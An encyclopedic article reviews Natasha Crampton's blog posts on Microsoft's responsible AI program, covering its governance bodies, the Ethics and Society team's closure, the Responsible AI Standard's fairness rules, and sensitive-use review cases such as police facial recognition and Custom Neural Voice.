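# Natasha Crampton's posts on Microsoft's responsible AI program

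## Natasha Crampton and her posts on the Microsoft On the Issues blog

Natasha Crampton is a lawyer from New Zealand and Microsoft's first Chief Responsible AI Officer. She leads the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's policy and procedures for artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2021 she has described that work on Microsoft On the Issues, the company's policy blog. Her posts cover who at Microsoft is responsible for AI and what rules its product teams must follow, including the review of projects that could seriously affect people's lives.

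In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Crampton wrote that Microsoft uses "responsible AI" to mean the steps it takes to make sure its AI systems uphold its AI principles. These steps include what she called practice (governance processes, policy requirements, tools and training) and culture, by which she meant getting employees to champion the principles themselves. Microsoft wrote those principles, so by this definition a system is responsible when it meets standards the company chose.

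### Crampton's career

Crampton comes from Auckland, according to *Calling Home*, a feature from RNZ, New Zealand's public radio. She earned degrees in law and commerce at the University of Auckland, majoring in information systems for her commerce degree, and then worked on copyright, privacy and internet safety at law firms in Australia and New Zealand, according to *Natasha Crampton*, an event biography from ChIPs, a network for women in technology and law. According to UN Global Compact's event biography, also titled *Natasha Crampton*, she was lead counsel to Microsoft's Aether Committee, a research-led group that advises the company on responsible AI, before she set up the Office of Responsible AI. She also joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in a personal capacity, according to the same biography.

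Event biographies usually come from the speaker or her employer, though nothing in these is contentious. More important for readers of the posts, Crampton founded the office she writes about. In May 2023 she reported to Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, who has co-signed two of the posts. She doesn't say in any later post whom she reports to, so that may have changed. She still held her title in September 2026, when Microsoft published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) with a foreword by her.

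### The blog and the list of posts

Microsoft's executives use On the Issues to set out the company's positions on law and public policy. The blog is neither independent nor reviewed. Microsoft files its articles under "Company News" on its main news site, on a page titled *On the Issues*. In late October 2026, the twelve newest items on the blog's *Responsible AI* category page were all by Microsoft executives. Two were by Crampton, and others covered the company's taxes, a surveillance bill in Congress and a $15.2 billion investment in the United Arab Emirates.

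A figure in one of the posts is only Microsoft's claim until someone else confirms it. Crampton does sometimes write things that don't flatter the company. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) conceded that its pre-release tests of speech-to-text software had not accounted well enough for the variety of people's speech. Such an admission is easier to believe than praise, but an academic study had revealed the problem two years before Microsoft published its account.

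Microsoft does not seem to keep a complete list of Crampton's writing. Its author page for her has only three posts: the one from May 2023, Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), and Smith and Crampton's *Global governance* (2024). An older stretch of the category page, also titled *Responsible AI*, includes her first post, *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (Microsoft, 2021). The June 2022 post is missing from that stretch, but Microsoft credits it to Crampton in the bibliography of a training module, *Summary*.

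Two other posts are easy to overlook. Smith and Crampton signed *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, the foreword to Microsoft's first annual transparency report, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI* tag page dates to 1 May 2024. Microsoft's *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act* (2025) first appeared on the company's Azure blog rather than On the Issues, though Microsoft also lists it under Crampton's name on its European policy blog. The three most recent posts are Hutson and Crampton's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) and Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). These bring the total to ten, but there could be more, since Microsoft's own lists have gaps like these.

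| Date | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2021 | Crampton | The program's governance structure, rules, training and tools |
| 21 June 2022 | Crampton | Publication of the second version of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI |
| 1 May 2023 | Crampton | Leadership, governance and staffing of the program |
| 27 October 2023 | Crampton | Progress on voluntary commitments, just before the UK AI Safety Summit |
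| 1 May 2024 | Smith and Crampton | Foreword to the first annual transparency report |
| 23 September 2024 | Smith and Crampton | A book on international AI governance; update of a post from 17 May 2024 |
| 15 January 2025 | Crampton | Compliance with the EU AI Act, for Microsoft and its customers |
| 20 June 2025 | Teresa Hutson and Crampton | Introduction to the second transparency report |
| 5 May 2026 | Crampton | Testing agreements with US and UK government institutes |
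| 1 September 2026 | Crampton | Introduction to the third transparency report and a restructured Standard |

### The history and principles behind the posts

The program was already a few years old when the first post appeared, and Crampton assumes readers know some of its history. Microsoft launched the Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts, in 2017. The committee helped draft six AI principles, which the company adopted in 2018. Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019 and issued the first version of the Responsible AI Standard to its staff that fall.

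Microsoft is less consistent about when the effort began. Smith and Crampton traced it to 2016, when the chief executive, Satya Nadella, set out an approach to AI investment. In an interview with Microsoft's UK news site, Crampton dated it to 2017 and the Aether Committee. She used both dates in her May 2023 post, writing in one paragraph that the work started "nearly seven years ago" and in another that it started in 2017. The difference matters little, except that phrases like "nearly a decade" in the later posts are counted from the principles and the committee, not from the binding rules, which came in 2019.

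Crampton refers to "our AI principles" throughout the first post without ever listing the six. She did list them in June 2022, and Microsoft elsewhere attaches a question to each, which gives a better idea of what they mean:

- Fairness: does the system allocate opportunities, resources or information fairly among the people it affects?
- Reliability and safety: does it work well under different conditions, including ones that its makers did not plan for?
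- Privacy and security: does its design support both?
- Inclusiveness: does its design include people of all abilities?
- Transparency: how might people misunderstand it, misuse it or misjudge what it can do?
- Accountability: what oversight keeps humans answerable and in control?

Transparency has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. The question is about users who might misjudge a product, and a company could answer it well while publishing very little about itself. (Microsoft uses the same word for its annual reports, which are about the company.)

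A bigger difficulty is that none of the six principles gives an engineer a test to pass. If a speech recognizer makes more errors with one accent than with another, the fairness principle implies that this is a problem, but it doesn't specify how large a gap is tolerable, who measures it, or whether the product can ship while the gap remains.

### What the first post set out to do

In January 2021, Crampton wrote about the gap between AI principles and practice. She said that principles had multiplied and people largely agreed on them, but that the hard work begins "when you endeavor to turn those principles into practices." Customers and others kept asking how Microsoft does this, she said, and her answer had four parts: a governance structure, a set of rules, employee training, and tools and processes for putting the rules into effect.

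Crampton wrote that facial recognition, large-scale language models and other sensitive applications raised questions for society as a whole, and that the post would not address them directly. Microsoft would take part in those discussions elsewhere. She left aside the public question of which uses a society should allow, but she did recount one of Microsoft's own decisions, to turn down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition.

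That choice is defensible, because a post about process is more useful to a customer trying to build a similar one, and a company has no special authority on what society should permit. But it also meant that the founding description of the program had almost nothing on large language models, which would soon dominate Microsoft's AI business. Crampton returned to facial recognition in June 2022, when she announced limits on who could use Microsoft's face services and for what. By May 2023 she was writing about new investment in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to models such as GPT-4, and about documentation for users of the new Bing. She never devoted a post to large language models, and her later posts discuss them as products to manage.

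### From internal structure to reports and partnerships

The first three posts are mostly about how Microsoft organizes itself. The clearest example is the May 2023 post, which Crampton built around two questions she had heard at a summit on generative AI, about how Microsoft does responsible AI and how prepared it was for the current moment. She answered by describing committees and reporting lines and giving a headcount, and she defended the closing of a team.

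Five months later, Crampton wrote a post for governments. In July 2023, Microsoft and other AI companies had agreed to the White House Voluntary Commitments, a set of pledges on AI safety, and before its summit that autumn the UK government asked leading developers to share their safety policies under nine headings. Crampton matched each step Microsoft had taken to a pledge. The company had expanded its AI Red Team, which works independently of the product teams and attacks systems to find their flaws. Bing's image generator now automatically disclosed that its pictures came from AI, and Microsoft had made research grants to 125 projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries.

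Outsiders can check some of what Microsoft reports, for example by inspecting an image for its label. It is harder to check the claim in Microsoft's October 2023 post that it had "enhanced" its guidance on modeling threats, because that guidance was internal.

Microsoft had also promised in July 2023 to publish a yearly report on its program, a commitment that went beyond the White House pledges. The first report came out in May 2024, and the accompanying blog post was its foreword. Smith and Crampton gave several reasons for publishing, including to "hold ourselves accountable". From then on, the reports could give the details of the program, so the blog could cover other topics.

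*Global governance*, which dealt with international policy, introduced a book of essays in which outside experts drew lessons from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Smith and Crampton concluded that AI needs three layers of governance (industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance) and that the international layer serves four purposes: managing global risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus and widening access to resources. In the September update, they added what they had heard in more than a dozen discussions of the book, including calls for policy to rest on stronger science, and praised the UN as a foundation for such work. Crampton also took part in this debate as a member of a UN advisory body. The post does not discuss how Microsoft governs its own AI.

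The EU AI Act post explains to customers how Microsoft was preparing for the law, whose first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, but it is also advocacy. Crampton noted that more than 60 secondary regulatory efforts would shape what the Act requires in practice, and she urged customers to have their say on them. She wrote that one open question was when a company that substantially fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025), published the same day as the post, reported that Microsoft was asking the EU to clarify how far developers must go to stop their customers from breaking the rules, under a law with fines of up to 7% of global revenue. Microsoft has a stake in the answer because it sells AI tools to the companies that would be doing the fine-tuning.

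By June 2025 the case for the program had become partly commercial. Hutson and Crampton wrote that trustworthy AI is good for business and cited a survey by the market research firm IDC. More than 75% of respondents who used responsible AI tools to manage risk said the tools had helped with things like data privacy, customer experience and brand reputation. The survey carries Microsoft's name and measures users' opinions of the tools, so it is weak evidence that the tools work.

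The two posts from 2026 focus even more on matters outside Microsoft. In May, Crampton announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test advanced models. The American work includes shared methods and datasets for adversarial testing. The British work covers dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft said it needs partners because testing for national security risks takes expertise that only governments have.

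In September she introduced the third annual report. Much of the post is about tools for agentic AI (systems that act on a user's behalf) and about partners, including 18 universities in an alliance for outside red-teaming. Her posts had discussed tools from the start. In 2021 these were mainly for Microsoft's own engineers, though customers also benefited, but in 2026 Microsoft was offering them to developers everywhere.

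Crampton named two internal bodies, the Office of Responsible AI and the Aether Committee, in her posts of January 2021 and May 2023, but in none of the other eight. Four posts mention sensitive uses review, the case-by-case check on high-impact projects, most recently in June 2025. In September 2026 she mentioned none of the three and referred only to "our responsible AI community". The Standard appears more often, in seven of the ten posts.

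Microsoft has not necessarily abolished the things Crampton no longer mentions. Her post introduces a long report, so she can leave details to it, and two sections of the 2026 edition cover the new Standard and how it works. However, someone reading the blog for the first time in September 2026 would learn the names of several tools and many partners, but not who at Microsoft can stop a product.

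## Who is responsible for AI governance inside Microsoft

Crampton gave her most detailed account of the program's structure in January 2021. She described a hub-and-spoke model, which Microsoft had already used for privacy, security and accessibility. In such a model, a central group (the hub) sets the rules, and people across the business (the spokes) apply them to their own products. This keeps the rules consistent while leaving their application to people who know the products better than a central group could.

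Microsoft's hub consisted of the Aether Committee, the Office of Responsible AI, and Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE). The spokes included the Responsible AI Champs, engineering and sales employees whom company leaders appointed to spread the rules.

| Body | Work | Answers to | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aether Committee | Expertise on the science and engineering of responsible AI, through working groups | Not stated | Advises |
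| Office of Responsible AI | Company policy, governance processes, review of sensitive uses | Brad Smith, through Crampton (as of May 2023) | Sets rules and reviews cases, but the posts do not specify who has the final say |
| RAISE | Systems and tools that help engineers carry out the rules | Not stated | Builds tools, with no stated power over products |
| Responsible AI Champs | Raising awareness, spotting problems, helping teams assess them | Not stated, though company leaders appoint them | Advise their teams |

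Only the Office of Responsible AI has any clear authority over AI governance inside Microsoft, and its remit is wide. It writes the company's internal rules, and because Microsoft lists legal expertise and public policy among the office's functions, it also works on the company's response to outside rules.

RAISE came out of Microsoft's experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Crampton wrote that the company had learned from it that new rules need engineering systems behind them. She described a plan for a "paved road" of tools built on Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for developing models. Engineers are more likely to run a fairness check if their usual software includes one. Crampton conceded that tools can't replace the harder thinking about what a system might do to people.

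The Champs are in a more awkward position. Crampton wrote that the hub empowers the spokes to run initiatives and "be accountable for them", which puts responsibility on the business. But the duties she listed for the Champs don't include the power to stop anything. A Champ who objects to a product has to persuade colleagues, who may be the ones trying to ship it, or take the matter to the Office. Crampton did not discuss this conflict of interest.

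### How a concern would move through the structure

Suppose an engineer is building software that ranks job applicants, and she suspects that it marks down older people. She might first go to the Champ in her part of the company, who can help her team think through the problem. The team also has to complete an impact assessment, a document on who the system affects and how. If the project counts as a sensitive use, the Office reviews it, and the review includes a deliberation if there is no precedent. Microsoft can then decline to build the system.

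Crampton didn't fully explain most of these steps. She wrote that qualifying cases "are reported" to the Office, but not who has to report them, so it is unclear what happens if an engineer thinks her project qualifies and her manager disagrees. She also didn't say who takes part in the deliberation, whether Aether's experts have a vote, who makes the final decision, or whether a product team can appeal. In her account of the California police case, she wrote that "we" had turned down the deal, without identifying who made that decision.

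According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees working on generative AI projects now answer a few factual questions, and an automated process then routes them to the requirements that apply. The outcome therefore depends less on whether somebody nearby spots a problem. It still depends on accurate answers, and Microsoft says it added quality checks for that reason. Cases do reach the Office from the spokes. For example, staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the sensitive uses cases that Microsoft reviewed in the year to June 2026.

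An employee who doesn't trust the usual route can use the company's whistleblower process, which Microsoft recently updated, partly to cover AI concerns. It is still unclear who can block a release. Microsoft describes the Office as giving "guidance" to product teams, and in a case study of its image models it says "assessment teams" reviewed the test results at every release checkpoint. Microsoft does not specify who on those teams could have refused a release or who could have overruled them.

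### The Responsible AI Council and the size of the staff

By May 2023, a new Responsible AI Council oversaw the whole program, chaired by Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. According to Microsoft, it brought together the research, policy and engineering teams that work on responsible AI, including Aether and the Office, and the business executives who had to carry out the rules. Below it, a senior leader in each core business group took charge of responsible AI there, supported by a growing network of "champions".

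The 2021 structure, as Crampton described it, had no body connecting the hub with the executives who run the business, and the Council fixed that weakness. Its chairs are presumably senior enough to overrule a product group. But Crampton presented the Council as a place for hard discussions and new ideas, and she gave no example of it delaying or stopping a product.

She also gave the first staffing figures in her posts. Nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the other 220 or so, it was a core part of their job. Microsoft promised to hire more people and to assign more of its existing staff to the work full time. Microsoft's first annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report* said that the responsible AI community had grown from 350 to over 400 members in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6%.

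The 2026 report gives no headcount for the same community. It gives training figures instead, such as more than 45 learning sessions since January 2026 with over 4,000 attendees. The earlier numbers are hard to interpret because Microsoft decides who counts as a member. The figure of 129 full-time staff is more informative than the total, but Crampton didn't break it down by team, so it's unclear how many reviewed products and how many wrote policy or did research.

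### The closure of the Ethics and Society team

The team whose closing Crampton defended in May 2023 was called Ethics and Society. About 30 people worked on it at its peak in 2020, among them philosophers as well as designers and engineers, according to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a March 2023 report in the technology newsletter Platformer. Crampton did not include the team in her description of the hub and the spokes the following year.

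The team belonged to Microsoft's AI organization and helped product teams work out what the company's principles meant for their designs. A former employee told Platformer that people would look at the principles from the Office and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how the principles applied and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product could do. Its last big project was to identify the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products.

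In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganization and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the change in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He said the pressure from Scott and from Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast was "very very high", so much of the team had to move. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because "the pressures remain the same".

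Montgomery also told the staff that the team was not going away but "evolving", as more of its work moved into the product teams. About five months later, on 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time. It was also competing with Google, and had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it gained would bring in $2 billion a year in revenue.

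#### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text with OpenAI's DALL-E. In testing, prompts with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, had produced images "almost impossible to differentiate" from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could hurt artists financially and bring Microsoft bad publicity. It also thought that few artists had agreed to let their work be used as training data, and it objected to new OpenAI terms that gave users full ownership of the images they made.

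The team proposed several remedies, including blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft had done neither when it launched the tool in a few test countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that its responsible AI team had done further work because of the memo.

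Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes. But its reply, as Platformer reported it, doesn't include details of those changes, so we can't judge whether they did anything about the copying of living artists. The memo is at least good evidence that the team was useful, because the team identified a problem before launch that artists and courts were soon arguing about. In February 2023 Getty Images sued a different company, Stability AI, over the use of more than 12 million of its images.

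#### Crampton's reply

Much of Platformer's story relies on accounts from unnamed current and former employees, who had reasons to think highly of their own work. The recording and the memo are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. They show that executives wanted speed and that Montgomery gave this as his reason for breaking up the team, but not that Microsoft skipped a required safety check.

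In the Fortune article *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) asked Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, how durable Microsoft's arrangements were. Bryson had visited the company several years earlier and found ethical principles embedded across it. She believed Microsoft had wanted to be on the right side, but said its approach was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center. A spokesperson told Meyer that the company had expanded the Office and put more people in product teams to make sure those teams followed the principles.

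The Office remained at the center, so Bryson's worry is not quite as serious as it sounds. But the Office wrote rules and reviewed individual cases, while the team that Microsoft closed had a different job, working with designers to apply the rules.

Crampton responded on 1 May 2023, about seven weeks after the story broke. She wrote that Microsoft had invested in the Azure OpenAI team and moved former Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It then made "the hard decision" to close the rest of the team, which affected seven people. She said the company's experience of which structures work best had guided the decision, and that no single team or discipline could have met its responsible AI goals.

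This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that nobody was left to connect the principles with product design. Thirty people cannot work closely with every product team at Microsoft, and specialists inside those teams may hear about problems earlier. The answer would be more convincing if Crampton had said how many people moved and whether they still had time for ethics work in their new jobs.

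She didn't respond to the other charges, and her post does not mention the memo, the recording, or Montgomery's assurance that the team would survive. The figure of seven is accurate, but it covers only the final reduction of a team that had been about four times as large.

The omission of the recording matters most because Crampton presented Scott's role as co-chair of the Council as a clear signal of Microsoft's commitment to responsible AI. Montgomery had named Scott as one of the two executives behind the pressure to ship quickly. A chair with power over technology can enforce the rules, which may be the best argument for choosing him. But it also means that one of the Council's leaders was pushing for the releases it was supposed to oversee, and Crampton did not explain how the Council deals with this.

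### The structure in 2026

Smith and Scott still lead the Council, which now meets quarterly. Microsoft describes the Council's members as corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales. Leaders within each division put policy updates into practice on the members' behalf, and champions in the product groups help with daily work. The people who run the program also report regularly on progress and risks to the board of directors' Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

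In 2023 Crampton listed researchers and policy specialists among the Council's members. The 2026 description includes only business executives. If the membership changed and the description isn't just shorter, the Council has become more of a management body, with more power to get things done and perhaps less independent expertise.

The Council can't make most of Microsoft's product decisions. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or more than 600 for every quarterly meeting. The Council may take up a few hard cases, but the vast majority of decisions must be made at lower levels, which Microsoft describes least clearly.

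It is also unclear what happened to Aether and RAISE. Aether still had a place on the Council in May 2023, but Crampton didn't mention RAISE in her post that month. Two months earlier, Platformer had counted three groups still working on responsible AI at Microsoft without naming them, though the number matches the 2021 hub. In the 2026 report, neither Aether nor RAISE appears in the account of the governance structure or in the chapters on how Microsoft builds and uses AI.

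The absence of Aether and RAISE from this account of the governance structure may mean little, because the Office of Responsible AI is missing from it too. The Office is mentioned only a few pages later, as the group that handles sensitive uses and runs a program for emerging technologies that it launched in 2025. The work that Aether and RAISE did has also continued. Microsoft credits a center inside Microsoft Research with new methods for evaluating AI, and describes shared internal tools that help teams follow the rules. Most likely, other groups absorbed the two bodies or Microsoft stopped using their names in public.

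### Microsoft AI's code of conduct

Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own MAI models, has also begun to write rules. On 14 September 2026 it opened a public consultation on its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) with a post titled *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft sets out how the division wants its models to behave, whereas the Office's Responsible AI Standard sets out what employees must do when they build or deploy AI.

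The draft code ranks itself above the policies of businesses that deploy a model, and those policies above users' preferences, according to *Microsoft’s AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, an analysis by AI governance consultant Hennis (2026). Under the code, models must never resist correction or shutdown and must not hide information from human auditors. If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the task.

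The code covers only MAI models, not the models from other developers that Microsoft uses or hosts. If an assistant draws on several models, the code could apply to only some of its answers. Microsoft AI said it was not yet training its models on the document. It planned a revised version for around the end of 2026, to guide development from 2027.

Hennis also notes that the code does not replace Microsoft's internal safety, legal or governance processes. MAI models therefore still have to meet the Standard. In its 2026 report, Microsoft used several of them as examples of how the Standard is applied. One of these, the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, went into public preview in August 2026, the month before the draft code came out.

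According to the same report, the division has taken on more of the testing. After the launch of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, Microsoft AI built its own safety-testing platform to complement the company's central ones, and used it for the next version. That fits the hub-and-spoke model, in which the people closest to a product do much of the work. But Microsoft does not mention the code in its account of the Standard, so it is unclear whether the Office will help check that the models follow the code.

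## How Microsoft's rules and its sensitive uses review work

Microsoft uses two processes to turn its AI principles into obligations for staff. The Responsible AI Standard applies to every AI project, and sensitive uses review applies to the riskiest ones. Nearly all public information about both comes from Microsoft, though the company has published the text of one version of the Standard.

### From the first Standard to the second

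Microsoft piloted the first version of its rules, from 2019, in 10 engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. The teams liked its examples of how problems with AI can arise, but sometimes struggled because it was so open-ended. They wanted concrete requirements and criteria, more tools and templates, and a closer fit with how they already developed software.

Version two of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard breaks each principle into goals and each goal into requirements, which are steps a team has to take. It also matches tools and practices to particular requirements. The published text has 17 goals, which vary widely in detail (Microsoft, 2022). The goal on quality of service has nine requirements, while the goals on privacy, security and accessibility have none of their own and refer to other company policies.

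Teams do much of the work through the impact assessment. A team completes it early, typically while still defining the product, and needs its reviewers' approval before development starts. The team must then update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. The compliance process in the team's own part of the company determines who the reviewers are, so the review is not independent of the business.

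Microsoft created Transparency Notes to give customers something between marketing and technical documentation, and wrote the first one for its face recognition service. Under version two, a team that offers a platform service to outside customers has to publish a note covering the service's limitations, the evidence of its accuracy and any uses that need extra care. Microsoft had published 33 notes by May 2024. Since January 2026, it has also published 20 "cards" for applications and platform services, which cover similar ground.

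### The speech-to-text study and the fairness rules

Crampton's best example of a failure that shaped the rules is speech recognition. In March 2020, an academic study found that speech-to-text software from across the industry had error rates nearly twice as high for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft hired a sociolinguist to help it understand how speech varies between communities and regions, and set out to collect more varied data. It had to work out how to collect recordings from communities respectfully, and learned to bring in experts earlier.

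Crampton wrote that the Standard "records the pattern we followed" in this work. The pattern is clearest in goal F1 of Microsoft's text, which calls for similar quality of service across demographic groups. A team building a new speech recognizer would have to:

1. Identify the groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older people with a particular regional accent.
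2. Check whether its data includes those groups, and collect more to close any gaps.
3. Choose its metrics, then set a target for the largest acceptable difference between groups and any minimum that every group should reach.
4. Test the system against those targets, and rework the data, features or training method where it falls short.
5. Document any "justifiable factors", such as background noise, that account for the remaining differences.
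6. Tell customers about those differences and the reasons for them.

This is much more useful to an engineer than the principle of fairness alone. However, Microsoft's text contains no number, so the team decides how large a gap is tolerable.

The team can set its limit in absolute or relative terms, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the software gets 2% of words wrong for one group and 4% for another. The gap of two percentage points would pass an absolute limit of three points, but the second group's error rate is twice as high, about the disparity that the 2020 study found. A team could therefore meet its own target with a product that repeats the problem that led to the rule.

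F1 doesn't bar the release of a product that misses its target. It requires the team to reconsider the design, consult a lawyer about trade-offs and publish any remaining gap. A reviewer could still object when the team updates its impact assessment before release. Similarly, under the goal on human oversight, if a system misses its release criteria, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until it can be closed.

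There is a good case for this flexibility, since equal performance may be impossible for some products and customers can plan around a weakness they know about. But it means F1 mainly requires Microsoft to measure performance, try to improve it and disclose weaknesses.

Crampton's 2022 post gives no error rates from after the changes, so it is hard to tell how well they worked for speech recognition. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes later tests of Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that can transcribe speech, and reports "very minimal differences" between groups. However, those tests focused on gender and age, while the gap in 2020 was between Black and white speakers.

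### The 2026 restructuring

The 2022 rules treated each AI system as a unit with defined uses, which made them harder to apply to generative AI. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and in 2024 and 2025 it issued separate guidance on topics such as persistent memory and agents that operate a computer. By then a single application might combine several models with outside tools and data, and different companies might have built the parts.

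In the year to September 2026, Microsoft reorganized the Standard around these differences, dividing it into two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. The Deployer Chapter, which is new to the Standard, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers through its own websites and products.

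The Developer Chapter sets separate core requirements for models, platform services (which customers use to build their own AI) and applications. These always apply. Scenario requirements apply only in specific cases, such as agentic AI or the most advanced models. A Microsoft agent that sends email, for example, would presumably have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents.

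One set of scenario requirements, the new Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. It requires techniques to prevent humanlike behavior and sets boundaries meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled, with stronger safeguards for young people. The 2022 text has no goal on emotional dependence, but it requires designers to guard against users relying too much on a system's output.

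This design lets Microsoft change the rules for agents without rewriting the rules for everything else, but it also creates a risk of misclassification. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out which capabilities or uses call for extra assessment. A team that gets this wrong may never see the requirements that matter most for its product.

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version, and Microsoft analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws in the process. But its 2026 report summarizes the requirements instead of reproducing them, so readers can't tell from it whether the new Standard is stricter than the old one or whether it keeps F1's rules on performance gaps.

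### Restricted uses and the EU AI Act

A team has to check whether a use is restricted before it considers whether its project is sensitive. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure on the OECD's website, describes restricted uses as ones with specific limits, typically on development or deployment. The Office of Responsible AI defines these uses and updates the list periodically. Under the new Deployer Chapter, a deployment in a restricted category can't go ahead.

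Crampton wrote in a January 2025 post on the EU AI Act that Microsoft would add restricted uses and update its contracts before the Act's first prohibitions took effect, according to MSDynamicsWorld's *Azure Updates*. Microsoft later reported that it had surveyed its engineering teams to find existing systems that might involve a banned practice, and had expressly prohibited customers from using its AI services for social scoring.

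### How a sensitive uses review proceeds

Microsoft defines restricted uses in advance and relies on its sensitive uses review for cases it can't define that way. Crampton wrote in 2021 that no set of rules could cover every case, so the company wanted a process for the "grey areas".

A project needs review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three triggers, which Microsoft illustrates with examples:

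- **Legal status or life opportunities:** the system could have a consequential effect on them, as when software prioritizes access to healthcare.
- **Physical or psychological injury:** the system could cause significant harm, as with a safety alert system in a factory.
- **Human rights:** the system could restrict or undermine them, as when cameras with computer vision in a public space discourage people from assembling.

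Including misuse makes the triggers much broader. A team can't avoid review just by saying that it intends its product for something harmless.

Under version two of the Standard, each team answers questions in the impact assessment that show whether its project is a sensitive use. If it is, the team must notify the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft extended this duty to employees across the company in its 2024 report.

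The Office then triages the case. If it has decided a similar case before, it can rely on that precedent. Otherwise, the review includes a deliberation. Particularly high-impact cases also go to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members include specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security. Relying on precedent saves time and helps the Office treat similar projects alike. But a mistake in an early case could carry over into later ones, and outsiders can't read the precedents.

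A review can end in a refusal, but judging by the cases Microsoft describes, it more often ends in conditions that go beyond the Standard. Some cases also lead to a new rule for later projects. Under version two, a team must follow any requirements that come out of the review. If a sensitive use needs stricter quality criteria and the system can't meet them, the Office decides how to proceed. Microsoft's text doesn't mention an appeal.

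The Office also runs an Emerging Technologies program for capabilities too new to have formal rules. It gives teams guidance that Microsoft calls "early steer", which can later become part of the Standard. Microsoft dates the program to 2025 and says it covers memory and computer-using agents. The work seems to have begun a little earlier, since Microsoft's previous report described a combined sensitive uses and emerging technologies team that drafted guidance on audio, image editing and agents in 2024.

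### What happened in particular cases

#### Facial recognition for a California police department

A local police department in California wanted to run real-time facial recognition on body cameras and dash cams during patrols. A false match could lead an officer to stop or arrest the wrong person, so the request seems to meet at least the trigger for legal status. Microsoft concluded that the use was premature and turned down the deal.

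Crampton gave a technical reason and a political one. Facial recognition is harder in an uncontrolled setting such as a street patrol, and Microsoft came to think that society needed to discuss the technology and governments needed to pass laws on it. Better software alone would therefore not have changed the answer.

She wrote that this case had produced a "redline" as early as 2018. That was before Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI, but the company dates the sensitive uses program to 2017. The line she described was quite narrow. It covered real-time recognition from officers' cameras on patrol, and she didn't say whether it extended to other police uses, such as searching recorded footage. Brad Smith had already spoken publicly about the refusal, but both accounts come from Microsoft.

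#### Custom Neural Voice

Custom Neural Voice makes a synthetic voice that sounds almost identical to a real person's. AT&T used it for a Bugs Bunny attraction in a store, and the insurer Progressive used it for an online version of its advertising character Flo. Someone could also use it to impersonate a speaker and deceive listeners.

After the review, Microsoft kept the product available but restricted which customers could use it, and set out acceptable uses in a Transparency Note and a code of conduct. It also added technical measures to help ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice. A customer who ignores the code of conduct still has to get past these measures.

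As of its 2025 report, Microsoft still limited the service to approved customers, and it prohibited them from impersonating political figures in a way that could mislead the public. It had applied the same approach to facial recognition, where customers need approval and government agencies must meet strict criteria.

#### Smart Impression

Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report, shows more clearly than most cases what conditions Microsoft can set. Microsoft requires the feature to be off by default, and requires the radiologist to review and sign off on a draft before it can enter a patient's record. The product team also tested for findings that the software invented or left out.

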